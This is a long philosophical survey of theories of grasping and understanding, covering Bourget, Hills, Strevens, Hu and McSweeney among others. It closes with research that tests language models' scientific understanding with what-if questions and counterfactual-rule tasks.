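In the third case, he recalls learning at school that the Sun's volume is about 1,300,000 times the Earth's. He found this easy to learn but hard to grasp until he came across a comparison with a basketball and an apple seed. He also describes, as Grimm does, someone who accepts every step of a proof and only later sees how the conclusion follows.

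People also know some facts that they can barely grasp. Most of us know that millions of people die of poverty every year, and some of us know that a tesseract is the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Bourget knows that the Sun's volume is about 1.412 × 10^18 cubic kilometres, but says that what runs through his mind would be the same if the numeral stood for a number ten times as big.

Grasping in Bourget's sense doesn't require truth. You can grasp Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and you would still grasp it if somebody proved it false. You can also grasp something while not thinking about it. Mary still grasps redness when she is asleep, because she is disposed to grasp it consciously when she needs to. Bourget calls the conscious episodes "occurrent" and tries to explain these first.

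### Two theories

According to the *inferential theory*, an occurrent thought is a grasping of its content to the extent that it has appropriate inferential connections to the thinker's other mental states. Bourget uses "inferential" broadly, to include cases where a thought causes someone to form an intention. Otherwise the theory couldn't account for the improvement in Jane's grasp, since she could always describe the risks of smoking as well as anyone.

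His own theory is that "to occurrently grasp P is to have a phenomenal experience with P as content." P can be any proposition, and the content of an experience is whatever it presents to you. When he looks at his keyboard, for example, his experience presents a silvery rectangle with small white squares in it.

### Counting consequences

Bourget first objects that nobody can say how much inferential ability a given degree of grasp requires. The natural measure is the share of a claim's consequences that a person can draw, so someone who can draw 10% of them has a 10% grasp. But every claim has infinitely many consequences. For example, if faulty wiring caused the fire, then either faulty wiring caused the fire or the moon is made of cheese, and one can keep adding alternatives without end. A finite brain can draw only finitely many of these consequences.

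Dividing a finite number by infinity gives no defined result, but we could instead consider longer and longer stretches of the list of consequences. Someone who can draw 1,000 of them can draw at most 10% of the first 10,000 and 0.0001% of the first billion. The share approaches zero, so nobody would grasp anything. If we avoid this by asking what a perfectly rational version of the person could infer, that version could infer every consequence, so anyone who could think a claim at all would grasp it completely.

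The argument refutes this measure, but none of the inferential accounts we have covered uses it. Hills lists six abilities, and Ylikoski cares about the variety of questions a person can answer. Neither would give anyone credit for adding irrelevant remarks about cheese. Inferential accounts can also rank people without percentages. If one pupil can draw every relevant conclusion that another can, and more, she has the better grasp. Bourget is right that no one has a precise rule for which conclusions are relevant, but this gap doesn't prove the accounts false.

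### How big the Sun is

Bourget next objects that a person can make all the right inferences and still not grasp a claim. He can infer from the Sun's volume that it is larger than his house, that he couldn't eat it and that it would make a bad tennis ball. He thinks he reasons about the figure as well as anyone could expect, yet he doesn't really grasp how big the Sun is.

These inferences are easy, and most of them would also follow if the Sun were the size of a mountain. But if the volume were ten times as big, the Sun would be about 2.15 times as wide (2.15³ ≈ 10), so from the same distance it would look more than twice as wide. Someone who saw this straight away would not treat the two numerals as interchangeable. A defender of the inferential theory can therefore attribute at least part of Bourget's poor grasp to inferences he doesn't readily make.

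The basketball may have helped him in the same way. A ball with 1,300,000 times the volume of another is only about 109 times as wide, because 109³ is about 1,300,000. People who hear the figure for volume may well picture a far greater difference in size, and they can correct this at a glance by looking at a scale model. But the model can also mislead them, because a basketball is about 24 cm across, so the Earth should be about 2.2 mm across, and an ordinary apple seed has several times the right volume. If the comparison improved Bourget's grasp, it did so by giving him a vivid experience of the wrong ratio, though he allows that what people grasp in such cases is vaguer than the exact figure.

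To remove the effect of new inferences, we could imagine a girl who has already worked out that the Sun is 109 times as wide as the Earth and then sees an accurate drawing. The drawing would probably still impress her. But if she could already answer every question the drawing helps other people answer, it is no longer obvious that she has gained any understanding rather than a more striking way of thinking about what she already understood.

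### What Mary gains

Bourget makes the same objection with colours. He quotes Knut Nordby, who saw no colours and had studied the physics of colour and the physiology of the eye. Nordby wrote that none of this knowledge could help him "to understand the true nature of colours". An expert like him might draw more correct conclusions about colours than most people who can see them. He could even call the experience that red things cause in other people R, and infer that a passing fire engine will give them R.

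One might reply that Mary gains new inferences when she leaves her room. Bourget thinks she gains few, and he later added that seeing colours might distract her and make her reasoning about them worse for a time. But she can now look at an unlabelled scarf and think that it is red, and she can remember the shade and tell whether a curtain matches. Before, she would have needed an instrument. Bourget counts all inference-like causal relations between mental states, so the step from seeing the scarf to thinking that it is red arguably counts too.

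This reply only partly succeeds. Mary seems to have learned what red looks like, and her ability to sort scarves seems to result from that. A computer with a camera can also sort scarves, but few people would say it knows what red looks like. So Mary's case is good evidence that grasping *some* facts takes experience.

However, colours are a special case, because knowing how they look is a large part of understanding them. A fire investigator who had never seen colours could understand why a house burned down as well as her colleagues do. She would be missing something about the flames, but she wouldn't need it to explain why the wiring started the fire.

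### A shape in plain view

Bourget also argues that people can grasp something without being able to infer anything interesting from it. If you look at the shape of the page or screen in front of you, he says, you grasp that shape perfectly just by seeing it. You might not realise that two identical triangles would make up the same rectangle. If you were bad enough at logic, you might even fail to infer that the shape is identical to itself. (He makes a similar point with Lipton's orrery.)

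Most people who look at a page also know that it will be shorter and wider if they turn it on its side, and roughly what size of envelope it needs. If someone saw the page as clearly as you do but had no idea about either, it would be strange to call her grasp of its shape perfect. And even if seeing is enough to grasp a rectangle, a person might need to make inferences to grasp an explanation of why something happened.

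### Why Jane quit

According to Bourget, the inferential theory also makes a good explanation of Jane's behaviour circular. The explanation, which seems informative, is that she began to act on her belief about smoking because she grasped it better. If grasping partly consists in being disposed to form the right intentions, the explanation amounts to saying that she became disposed to act on her belief because she became disposed to do so.

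Hills could answer, as with the fragile glass, that a disposition can still explain something. She could also leave intentions out of her account, as her list of six abilities does. Jane would then have grasped the danger all along, and her colleague's illness would have changed her motivation. This reasonably describes someone who could always explain exactly why she ought to quit.

Bourget considers the objection that Jane quit because she was upset, and responds partly by comparing her with people who give to charity. Photographs of a few individuals persuade people to give more readily than statistics about millions do. He argues that sympathy alone can't explain this, because we would still need to know why the statistics don't arouse it. He doesn't believe that our morals are extremely inconsistent, and thinks it more likely that the facts "do not fully enter our minds" until we see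 them in detail.

He agrees that Jane's sadness could in principle have made her quit directly, but says the example is meant to be one where a better grasp made the difference. He can stipulate that about a fictional character, but then the story is not evidence that such cases occur. A real smoker in Jane's position might have believed that smoking kills people while tacitly assuming that it wouldn't kill *her*. The news could have changed that assumption, or just frightened her.

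The point about sympathy is better, since something must explain why photographs work. But vivid experiences can move people without improving their understanding. Some visitors to a tall building know its glass floor is safe but are too scared to step on it. Looking down makes the drop vivid to them, yet they don't understand their situation any better than the people who walk across.

### Experiences that nobody notices

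The phenomenal theory easily explains why we can't grasp tesseracts or millions of deaths, since we can't experience them. It is less clear how anyone could experience the fact that a conclusion follows from its premises. Bourget answers that consciousness includes more than sights, sounds and feelings, because there is also something it is like to think. He suggests that we fail to notice most of these experiences because noticing and reporting them takes memory, attention and language, which we mostly need for thinking about the world.

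He may be right, but this makes his theory hard to test. If a mathematician says that she was aware only of symbols when she finally followed a proof, Bourget can reply that she had another experience and missed it. The proof is also the example most like an explanation. It doesn't separate his theory from its rival, because someone who has the experience of seeing how the conclusion follows usually also has the ability to say which premise the argument could do without.

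Bourget also needs to explain why grasping a claim helps people to reason with it. He points out that most theories that try to explain consciousness in other terms connect it with the control of reasoning and decisions. In some, information is conscious when it is in a "global workspace", where many parts of the mind can use it. If such a theory is correct, having a conscious experience at least partly consists in being able to use its content, so the phenomenal theory is closer to the inferential theory than it looks.

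### Grasping part of a thought

The 2017 paper treats grasping as all or nothing. On this view, someone who seems to partially grasp that the Sun is 1,300,000 times bigger than the Earth fully grasps a different, vaguer claim. Bourget's *A Phenomenal Theory of Grasping and Understanding* replaces this with a theory of partial grasp. He calls a thought "graspy" to the extent that it consists of experiences, or dispositions to have experiences, of close versions of all its constituents.

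Something is a *constituent* of a claim if nobody could experience the claim without experiencing that thing. For example, you can't experience a square next to a circle without experiencing squareness. A "close version" of a constituent is a less precise form of it. Experiences *constitute* a thought only if they are the thought or give it its content.

His new example is Tara, a twelve-year-old who reads the figure for the Sun's volume and later finds a scale drawing. She can't experience the Sun and the Earth themselves, or a ratio of exactly 1,300,000, but she can see two circles that represent spheres with about the right ratio and think that the Sun is *that* much bigger than the Earth. The drawing supplies the "that much", so her thought is partly graspy. Thinking about the Sun while happening to notice a basketball next to a seed would not be enough, because the experience would contribute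 nothing to the thought. After she puts the drawing away, her thoughts can still be graspy if she is disposed to bring it back to mind.

Bourget thinks people can experience causes, danger and living things, but not viruses or electrons. As a rough guide, he suggests that our experience extends to whatever our prehistoric ancestors often needed to think about. It follows that nobody fully grasps why faulty wiring starts fires. People can still partly grasp it, since anyone can experience heat and burning.

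Suppose the boy in the burned house watches a film in which a wire glows and sets fire to the wood beside it. He can now experience most of the parts of the explanation that anyone can experience. He can probably also say that the house would have survived if the wood had been further from the wire, but he still doesn't know whether a new fuse would have helped. Bourget could say that the electrician, who does know, is disposed to have more of the relevant experiences. But the obvious way to decide which experiences are relevant is to ask which would help answer questions about the fire.

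He had rejected an earlier version based on similarity because he saw no satisfactory way to say what makes two contents relevantly similar. The phrase "close versions" has much the same problem. It is no more exact than his opponents' "appropriate" inferential connections, so he can't fairly criticize only them for being vague.

Another of his new examples comes closer to reasoning. Sue is a philosophy student who has learned that one kind of fact *supervenes* on another if no two possible worlds differ in the first without differing in the second. Her teacher asks whether the existence of a god who necessarily exists would supervene on the number of stars. She can't tell at first, but years later she talks herself through it and sees that such a god would exist in every possible world. No two worlds would differ in that respect, so the answer is yes.

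Bourget says Sue experiences the logical structure of the claim by putting it into words, though she doesn't experience gods or stars. He accepts that the same processing might in principle be unconscious, but says that in people like Sue it is conscious, and that he wants to explain how people actually grasp things. That aim is sensible, but it leaves open whether a thinker with the same processing and no consciousness would lack anything that matters to understanding the claim.

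### Experience without reasoning

If experience is enough for grasping, something that can't reason at all could grasp a complicated claim. Critics have asked Bourget to imagine a person whose experiences have no connection with the rest of their mind, or a beaver that somehow experiences a proposition far too difficult for it to reason about. It seems odd to say that the beaver grasps the proposition. Hu has also criticised the phenomenal theory.

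Bourget compares these cases to a revelation so absorbing that, for a moment, a person can't think about anything else. He would say that this person grasps what was revealed, and he asks why it should be different if the absorption were permanent. One difference is that the absorbed person still has the ability to reason and will soon be able to use the revelation, while the beaver never will.

His other reply is that far-fetched cases don't matter. He uses "grasping" as a name for whatever Mary, Tara and the others have in common, just as "whale" names a kind of animal whose nature biologists had to discover. So our intuitions about beavers are no better evidence than the opinion of someone who knows no biology and thinks whales are fish. He gives a similar answer to an objection about language models.

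Starting from realistic cases is fair, but everyone in them has conscious experience as well as the ability to reason, so the cases can't show that experience alone would be enough. The common factor might equally be a combination of the two.

#### Abstract mathematics

Students often understand a piece of mathematics only after many exercises. This seems to favour the inferential theory, because exercises make people better at drawing conclusions. Bourget replies that practice also teaches students to call up useful experiences. For example, someone working with many dimensions may picture two or three of them. He adds that we probably never fully grasp most abstract mathematics.

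The diagonal of a tesseract is a good test. A square with sides of length 1 has a diagonal of √(1 + 1) = √2. Adding an edge at right angles to that square gives the long diagonal of a cube, √(2 + 1) = √3. Adding another edge at right angles to the cube gives the long diagonal of a tesseract, √(3 + 1) = 2. Each step involves only a flat right-angled triangle, which anyone can picture, even though nobody can picture the whole tesseract.

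This supports Bourget's suggestion that pictures of parts help people to understand things they can't picture as a whole. But someone who follows these steps seems to understand completely why the diagonal is 2, even though she can't visualise a tesseract. If she had visualised all the triangles without noticing that each step adds 1 under the square root, she would have had the visual experience but wouldn't have understood why the answer is a whole number.

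### Seeing clearly, and matching thought to experience

In *The Clarity of Understanding*, El Shazly defends a related theory on which grasping is a distinct kind of conscious experience called "clear perception". On this view, people can explain and infer because they perceive something clearly, so Hills's abilities result from grasping rather than constitute it. El Shazly also concludes that testimony can't transmit understanding, since nobody can perceive something clearly just by taking another person's word for it. Grimm's friend who arrives late and only has to say "traffic" looks like a counterexample, but El Shazly could answer that the word prompts you to see the connection for yourself. Bourget takes El Shazly to mean that only perceptual experience is sufficient for grasping, and disagrees. He thinks Mary can grasp redness equally well by imagining it, and that we need perception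 only for very specific shades.

McSweeney, in *Why Mary Left Her Room*, accepts Bourget's case against the inferential theory but thinks that experience has to connect with what a person already thinks. She adapts Edmund Husserl's idea of *fulfilment*, in which you think of something in the abstract, have an experience that presents it (or a model of it), and then match the two in a further mental act. Mary might be so overwhelmed by her first red tomato that she can't connect it with anything she knows, and so doesn't grasp that tomatoes are red. Someone who has read many unillustrated books about agave plants might be able to say which of two species has wider leaves, but not to tell the plants apart or imagine the difference. McSweeney thinks she doesn't grasp the difference. This is a plausible addition to Bourget's theory, though the agave expert might fail to grasp the difference because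 she lacks the ability to recognise the plants.

McSweeney thinks each match usually gives only a partial grasp. To grasp fully that a table is made of wood, you would have to match the thought to every experience that fits it, real or imagined, from every angle and in every light. This describes getting to know a table more naturally than it describes grasping an explanation, because you wouldn't learn why a seesaw balances by looking at it from a hundred angles.

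McSweeney suggests in a note that defenders of phenomenal and inferential theories may be talking about different things. Another of her papers, *Understanding in Science and Philosophy*, supports this. It discusses wave function realism, a theory in physics on which the world is fundamentally a single field in a space with an enormous number of dimensions. People can't imagine such a world, so they can hardly grasp in her sense that it exists. But the theory might still correctly explain what we observe.

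Her own migraine example is the reverse. When she feels a migraine coming on, she has an excellent grasp of that fact but almost no idea why it is happening.

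## Grasp as recognition or as counterfactual reasoning, from 2024

On Strevens's *recognition account*, a person grasps a property to the extent that she can recognise things that have it. He introduces the idea with two students who give right answers by rote but understand little. McSweeney describes an agave expert who has only read about the plants and can't tell two species apart. On Strevens's account, she grasps the difference poorly because she can't tell them apart.

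### Two students

Biologists' models often assume that the animals in a group mate at random. Where this is badly wrong, biologists may keep the assumption and change the number of animals in the model. This number is the *effective population*, the size of an idealised group whose genes would change by chance as fast as those of the real group.

Suppose a herd of deer has 10 breeding males and 90 breeding females. A textbook formula gives an effective population of

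4 × 10 × 90 / (10 + 90) = 36.

The number is so far below 100 because every calf has one father, so half the genes in the next generation come from only 10 animals. Suppose we pick one copy of a gene from each of two calves. The chance that both copies came from fathers is 1/4, and the chance that it was the same father is then 1/10, which makes 1/40. For mothers it is 1/4 × 1/90, or 1/360. The total is 1/36. In an idealised group of N animals, the chance that two copies came from the same parent is 1/N, so in this respect the herd is like a group of 36.

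Strevens's biology student has memorised several such formulas and when to apply them. Using one, he gets 36 and correctly works out how fast rare variants of a gene will die out. He learned all this from an expert, so he knows the explanation. But he doesn't know why he is using this formula, or why the model needs any number other than 100.

Suppose a herd with equal numbers of each sex has 100 breeding animals in one generation, 10 in the next and 100 in the one after. A student who knows only the formula for unequal sexes might average the three sizes and get 70. Someone with the general idea would instead average the chances of a shared parent, which are 1/100, 1/10 and 1/100. The average is 0.04, or 1/25, mostly because of the generation of 10, so the effective population is 25.

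The other student learned by rote where to draw the arrow for a slope's push on a block. On a frictionless slope of 30 degrees, the push is cos 30°, or 0.87, times the block's weight. He might give the same answer for a car going round a frictionless track banked at 30 degrees, at the speed where it slides neither up nor down. But the car stays at the same height, so the upward part of the track's push must equal the car's weight, which makes the push 1/cos 30°, or 1.15, times the weight. Strevens says that beginners sometimes add arrows almost at random until the idea "clicks", and can then place these forces in an unlimited range of set-ups.

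Both students fail on unfamiliar questions, and Strevens himself attributes their poor grasp to this. So neither example shows that grasp is more than a wide and reliable ability. To show that, he would need a student who places every force correctly in every set-up and still lacks something, but he says he finds no fault with a student who can place them all correctly.

### Knowing one when you see one

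The biology student needs more than a definition, because he could memorise the definition of effective population and still have no idea how to use it. Dog owners, however, can follow an explanation of why dogs have such a good sense of smell, though hardly any of them could define a dog. Strevens thinks it is enough that they can recognise one.

He uses "recognition" broadly, for any inference that something is an instance of some property. You can recognise that 41 is prime, or that there is a black hole at the centre of the galaxy. Your grasp of a property improves as you recognise its instances more accurately and can recognise a wider variety of them, including merely possible ones. Speed makes no difference, so practising long division makes you faster without improving your grasp of division.

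The signs you rely on can be indirect. Whether an animal is a dog may depend on its ancestry, which you can't see, but a dog's looks and behaviour are reliable signs of that ancestry. Less reliable signs improve your grasp less. Knowing that flamingos are pink improves your grasp of what a flamingo is only slightly, because the colour comes from their diet and the young ones are white.

For Strevens, one way of recognising an instance is enough for grasp, even if you will never get to use it. He can't spot forged paintings in a gallery, but he could recognise any forgery if he watched the forger make it. He concludes that he grasps perfectly well what a forgery is, because grasp depends on what he could recognise in principle.

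### The child and the primes

Hills's tests cover both reaching a conclusion and using it. Strevens thinks grasp is "one-sided", meaning it depends only on detecting a property, not on using the result.

Strevens's example is a child who is good at arithmetic and has just learned what a prime number is. Given 51, she tries a few divisors and finds that it is 3 × 17. But she can't prove anything about primes, such as that there are infinitely many. Strevens says that she has a firm grasp of what a prime is, because she knows exactly which numbers she is thinking about, but that she doesn't understand the role of primes among the other numbers. He considers grasping the property only a first step toward that understanding.

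This is convincing about primes, but few properties in science are so easy to detect. To recognise that a glass rod carries an electric charge, you have to know that rubbing it with silk charges it, or that a charge can produce sparks. Anyone who can detect charge therefore knows a good deal about its causes and effects. Strevens accepts this, so for properties like charge his account requires much the same abilities as Hills's.

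### Instruments and other people's help

After the Second World War, physicists had more photographs of particle tracks than they could inspect, so they hired people with no physics background to scan them. A good scanner could reliably pick out proton tracks without having much idea what a proton was, which looks like excellent recognition with hardly any grasp.

Strevens replies that recognition counts only if you can do it without help from anyone else. The scanner can't, because she has no idea how to produce the photographs. It doesn't matter that somebody taught her which tracks to look for. Dog owners also learned from other people which animals are dogs, but they can now find out for themselves by looking. (What counts as help is harder to say for a language model, which learns from text that people wrote.)

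Recognition can rely on instruments, provided that you could work out how to use them. If you came across an unlabelled microscope, you could point it at small things whose structure you already knew, discover that it magnified them, and then use it to identify bacteria. Even without a microscope, an ancient Greek who could have worked out what one did already had some grasp of the invisible structure of things.

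Strevens regards eyes as detectors like any other, which we learned to use as infants. Someone who goes blind keeps her grasp of colours because she still knows how to identify them with working eyes. Strevens uses the same idea to explain why most people have a much better grasp of what a planet outside the solar system is than of what dark energy is. They would recognise such a planet if they were orbiting it, even though most are too far away for anyone to reach in a lifetime.

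The rule against help gives a plausible result in the scanner's case, but it doesn't seem to identify what she is missing. Suppose she learned to run the whole apparatus from a manual and could then produce the photographs herself. She might still have very little idea what a proton is. The rule also has an awkward consequence for experiments too large for one person to run. Strevens accepts that few scientists, perhaps none, may firmly grasp some of the things they study, and that only the group does.

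### Four numbers on a list

An example with a made-up word raises more problems for the account. Suppose mathematicians define a "thrime" as a prime between 15 and 30. They tell a beginner that "thrime" names a mathematical property and that the numbers that have it are 17, 19, 23 and 29, but they don't tell her what the property is. She can now sort every number into thrimes and non-thrimes without a mistake, yet she has little or no grasp of what a thrime is.

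Strevens revises his account to deal with this. In the final version, you grasp a property to the extent that whatever enables you to think about it *also* enables you to recognise it. The beginner can think about thrimes only because she has the word, but she recognises them by the list. The list doesn't determine which property she is thinking about, since infinitely many properties belong to exactly those four numbers. A definition enables you both to think about a property and to recognise it, and so does a dog owner's familiarity with dogs. The revision also explains the scanner case better than the rule against help does, because the person in it can think about protons only by borrowing the physicists' word.

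The beginner is the nearest Strevens comes to someone who gives all the right answers without grasp. She is like a tiny version of Block's table of conversations, except that all her answers are to the same question. She couldn't say that 31 would join the list if mathematicians raised the upper limit from 30 to 35. The example is good evidence that perfect *recognition* is not enough for grasp, but not that perfect inference is insufficient, because she can't make some inferences about thrimes.

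### Hu's what-if questions

Hu's *Grasping a proposition* makes inferences of this kind central. Hu starts with someone who can deduce a = GM/r² from Newton's laws and use the Earth's mass and radius to correctly calculate about 9.8 metres per second squared, but who has hardly any idea what force and mass are. Philosophers who identify grasp with inferential ability therefore need to say that formal deduction is not enough and that a person must also draw conclusions from what the claim means. Hu attributes this view to de Regt, Newman and Miloud Belkoniene ("Grasping in Understanding", 2023).

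Hu's own *counterfactual account* is a version of it. One grasps a claim if and only if one mentally processes it in a way that enables relevant counterfactual reasoning. Three kinds of question are relevant to any claim, and they are easy to apply to the claim that faulty wiring caused the fire:

- According to the claim, what else would be different if something had been different? For example, would the house still be standing if the wires had been sound?
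- Would the claim itself still be true? It wouldn't be if someone had cut off the electricity that morning.
- Would we have reason to doubt it? We would if investigators had found petrol all over the floor.

The last kind is about evidence as well as causes, so it goes beyond Grimm's modal account. It resembles what Khalifa's investigator does when she compares rival explanations.

This approach also helps with mathematics, which was awkward for Grimm because mathematical truths could not have been different. Hu discusses the claim that 0.999… = 1. One proof calls the decimal x, subtracts x from 10x to get 9x = 9, and concludes that x = 1. Somebody who grasps the claim can say whether it could be proved without that subtraction. It could, because 1/3 is 0.333…, and three times that is 0.999…. She can also say whether we should doubt the claim if we had good reason to think there were gaps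 between the real numbers. That question makes sense because, although there couldn't be such gaps, we could have misleading evidence for them.

Some of Hu's other questions are much too easy. One is whether 0.999… would still equal 1 if a president signed an order declaring people's intuitions about numbers always right. Anyone who knows that presidents have no power over arithmetic can answer that, even without knowing what the dots mean. Hu says relevance comes in degrees and probably depends on context, but doesn't offer a theory of it. The account therefore has the same gap as Hills's, which doesn't specify how different the new cases should be.

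Hu also thinks that grasping a claim *explains* the ability to answer these questions, whereas Strevens identifies grasp with an ability. But Hu doesn't defend this view, and says that the paper's main arguments don't depend on it.

### Mary's child

Hu uses two cases against the phenomenal theory. Mary, who knows all the science of colour, shares her black-and-white room with a child. They both believe that ripe tomatoes are red. Mary can say whether a tomato without the pigment lycopene would look red to people outside, and what colour a ripe tomato would look under green light (black). The child can't answer either question. Hu thinks Mary obviously has the better grasp, though neither has ever seen red.

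Hu acknowledges that a defender of the phenomenal theory can answer that Mary is only better at reasoning with the claim. So Hu gives a second case, in which Mary leaves the room and looks at a red tomato but takes it to be green. She has the experience, but it hasn't improved her grasp. This is good evidence that experience isn't enough for grasp, but McSweeney already agrees with that, since she requires Mary to match the experience with the thought.

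Hu replies that Mary might match them only because a companion tells her which tomato is red, or because she makes a lucky guess. To grasp the claim, she must be able to match them reliably by herself. She would then get it right even if the tomato were bigger, and wouldn't call it red if it were green. Hu counts this as counterfactual reasoning, so the best version of the phenomenal theory is already partly inferential.

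The theory's remaining claim is that experience is necessary. Hu objects that, if so, nobody could grasp Fermat's Last Theorem, and even Heisenberg had no good grasp of quantum mechanics. This would not trouble Bourget much, because he already doubts that we fully grasp most abstract mathematics. Richard Feynman's remark that nobody understands quantum mechanics might seem to support Bourget, but Hu suggests Feynman meant that physicists who grasp what quantum mechanics claims still struggle to see how it could be true. That is a guess about Feynman, but the distinction is sensible.

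Hu still has to explain what Mary gains when she first sees red and identifies it correctly. On Hu's account, she can now say how seeing a red tomato would differ from seeing a black-and-white picture of one. But Mary had read everything people say about colours, so she could already have told you that red looks more like orange than like green, and that people call it warm. If a correct verbal answer is enough, she could do most of this before she left. If she has to know the answer from her own experience, then Hu's account includes part of the phenomenal theory, at least for claims about how things look. This makes little difference to most explanations, since you don't need to have seen a flame to work out what a fuse would have prevented.

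Strevens doesn't require experience either. Hu points out that Mary could identify red tomatoes from inside her room if she had a machine that measured the wavelength of the light they reflect.

### A large prime

Hu uses the prime number 95,369 to argue against Strevens. Suppose you know what a prime is and can rule out some large numbers at a glance, but can't recognise any prime above 10,000 by yourself. You can still reason about the claim that 95,369 is a prime above 10,000. For example, if you added 831 to it, you would get 96,200, which ends in 0 and so isn't prime. And if the claim is true, a friend who thinks that every number ending in 9 is divisible by 3 must be wrong. Hu concludes that you have some grasp of the claim, although you can't recognise any instance of the property it mentions.

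This example runs into trouble because you *could* recognise 95,369 as prime, by dividing it by each of the 63 primes up to 307 and finding a remainder every time. If it weren't prime, at least one of those primes would divide it exactly. The work would be tedious, but Strevens cares about what you could recognise in principle, not how quickly you could do it. If you couldn't do it even with unlimited time and paper, it would be fair to wonder whether you knew what a prime was.

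Hu also distinguishes grasping a *proposition*, which you can do without knowing whether it is true, from grasping a *fact*. Hu concedes that grasping a fact plausibly requires recognising what makes it true, and therefore recognising some instances of each relevant property. But to understand why a house burned down, you have to grasp what actually happened. If that means grasping facts, Strevens may be right about understanding-why even if Hu is right about propositions.

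The two accounts are also more alike when applied to causes. Strevens mainly explains what it is to grasp simple properties, and says only in outline that grasping a causal structure is being able to recognise it. Someone might be able to recognise frayed cables and burned houses without being able to recognise that one had caused the other. To recognise the causal link, she would have to distinguish a fire that the cable caused from one that merely broke out near it, and the obvious way is to ask whether the house would have burned if the cable had been sound.

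### Responding to reasons

In *Developing an Understanding-Oriented Epistemology for the Environment*, Wheatley (2025) proposes instead that how well you grasp something depends on how well placed you are to respond to the reasons it gives you. She defines a reason as a fact that counts in favour of doing, believing or feeling something. For example, the fact that your glass contains poison is a reason not to drink from it, even if you don't know the poison is there.

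To be well placed, you need a mental representation that preserves the features that give you reasons, an ability to treat those features as reasons, and a non-accidental connection with the facts. The representation doesn't have to be conscious. Wheatley borrows the philosopher Catherine Elgin's example of a commuter who has a feel for when to change lines on the New York subway. The commuter can't draw a map or state the rules she follows, and Wheatley suggests that thinking about them might only slow her down.

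Wheatley sees recognition as valuable when it helps people respond to reasons. Someone who recognises that animals are sentient, for example, is better placed to see what is wrong with making them suffer. She says much the same about the abilities Hills describes and the sense of how things would vary that Grimm describes. Her view also suggests which what-if questions are relevant. If you want to prevent another fire, you need to know what would have happened with a fuse, but not what would have happened with a cable of a different colour.

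Wheatley's view works less well for things that give us hardly any reason to do anything. She says that even the arrangement of raindrops on a window gives us reasons, such as a reason to feel bored or to look at something else. But a physicist who knows why the drops settled where they did understands them better than a child who is just as ready to look away. Wheatley can say that the physicist is better placed to respond to reasons for further beliefs, such as beliefs about where the drops would have settled on a dirtier pane. That seems right, but then the physicist's advantage is that he can correctly infer more about raindrops.

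## Testing language models for the abilities, 2023 to 2026

Researchers can test a language model for most of the abilities that philosophers have identified with grasp without first settling whether the model is conscious. In *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (2024), Barman, Caron and colleagues, including De Regt, proposed a test for both people and machines that adapts De Regt's theory of intelligibility. They set consciousness aside, saying that the assumption that understanding requires it is unsupported and doesn't help measure how much an agent understands.

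### What, why and what if

According to Barman and colleagues, how well an agent understands a phenomenon depends on three things, and each has its own kind of question:

1. Whether the agent has a sufficiently complete representation of the phenomenon. *What-questions* test this, such as what the charge of the electron is.
2. Whether it can produce consistent explanations that fit the observations. *Why-questions* test this.
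3. Whether it can draw a wide range of correct conclusions about how things would have been different. *What-if questions* test this.

One of their examples is a weight bobbing on a spring. They ask what would happen to the period, the time the weight takes to go down and up again, if the spring constant (a measure of stiffness) changed. The period is

T = 2π√(m/k),

where m is the mass and k the spring constant, so a spring four times as stiff would halve the period. They also ask what would happen if the spring broke. The formula is no help with that, because it assumes an unbroken spring.

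The why-questions test the second of Hills's six abilities, explaining something in one's own words. The what-if questions test what Grimm identified with grasp, a sense of how things would vary. A reviewer suggested that what-if questions alone would be enough. Barman and colleagues kept the others so that a system that can explain something but can't reason about hypothetical cases would get credit for partial understanding.

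In 2022, Krenn and colleagues proposed that a machine understands a theory if it can teach a student so well that a referee can't tell the student's explanations from the machine's. Barman and colleagues object that a good teacher could fail this test because of a bad student, and that a teacher and student who were equally wrong would pass. They would rather test the student before and after the lesson, and test the teacher separately.

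Barman and colleagues argue for judging machines by their answers mainly because we judge people this way; examiners, for example, don't inspect pupils' brains. But examiners already know a good deal about pupils, including that they haven't read a large part of the internet. The question about the stiffer spring may appear many times in a language model's training data. Barman and colleagues recommend keeping the answers off the internet and asking about unusual contrasts, such as why one patient rather than another got better with the same treatment.

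De Regt has doubts about the project himself. In Brain Inspired's *BI 225 Henk De Regt* (2025), a podcast interview, he said he was "still hesitant to say that it's real understanding". The benchmark drops his requirement that a scientist have an intelligible theory, which he had developed with human scientists in mind. He thought AI systems might turn out to have theories in some form, but he also suggested that what machines can do for scientists may be a more interesting question than whether they understand. His group was still collecting questions and answers from experts.

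He has since relaxed the requirement. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) follows a suggestion by Kostić and Khalifa and asks for an intelligible *representation* instead of a theory, because biologists, neuroscientists and psychologists often build models with little help from any general theory. A machine would then need no theory, but somebody would still have to show that it has a representation and can use it.

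### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules

Changing a rule in a familiar task makes it less likely that a model has already seen the answer. Wu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, for example by asking models to add in base 9. In base 9, you carry when a column reaches nine instead of ten. To add 45 and 36, you add 5 and 6, which makes one nine with two left over, so you write 2 and carry 1. The answer is 82, whereas in base 10 it is 81. Someone who knows why we carry can adapt the method. The test therefore measures whether a model can apply the reason behind a procedure to a new case, which is close to Hills's fourth ability.

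*A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) reports that Wu and colleagues tested models including GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 on 11 tasks. The models did substantially worse under the altered rules, with or without a prompt to reason step by step, though they mostly did better than chance. Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models had understood the new rule. For base 9, a check might be to ask which number comes after 18 (it is 20). GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did worse on the tasks under the altered rules.

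This is good evidence that the models of 2023 relied partly on habits that suited the usual rules. It is weaker evidence that they had no grasp of addition, because most people would also make more mistakes in base 9, though people who understand carrying can get the sums right if they take their time.

Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, gave a harder task of the same kind to three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zhang used everyday language to describe worlds with different laws of physics. Given 10 to 12 observations, a model had to work out the rules, state them precisely, predict what would happen in new situations, and then look for mistakes in its own work.

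In one world, force equals mass times velocity, F = mv, so a cart moves at a steady speed while you push it and stops when you let go. Pushing twice as hard doubles the speed and halves the time the cart takes to cross a room. In our world, force produces acceleration. Without friction, a cart starting from rest takes a time of √(2md/F) to travel a distance d, so pushing twice as hard only cuts the time to about 71% of the original. A model that reverted to Newton's physics would correctly predict that the cart arrives sooner, but it would get the size of the change wrong.

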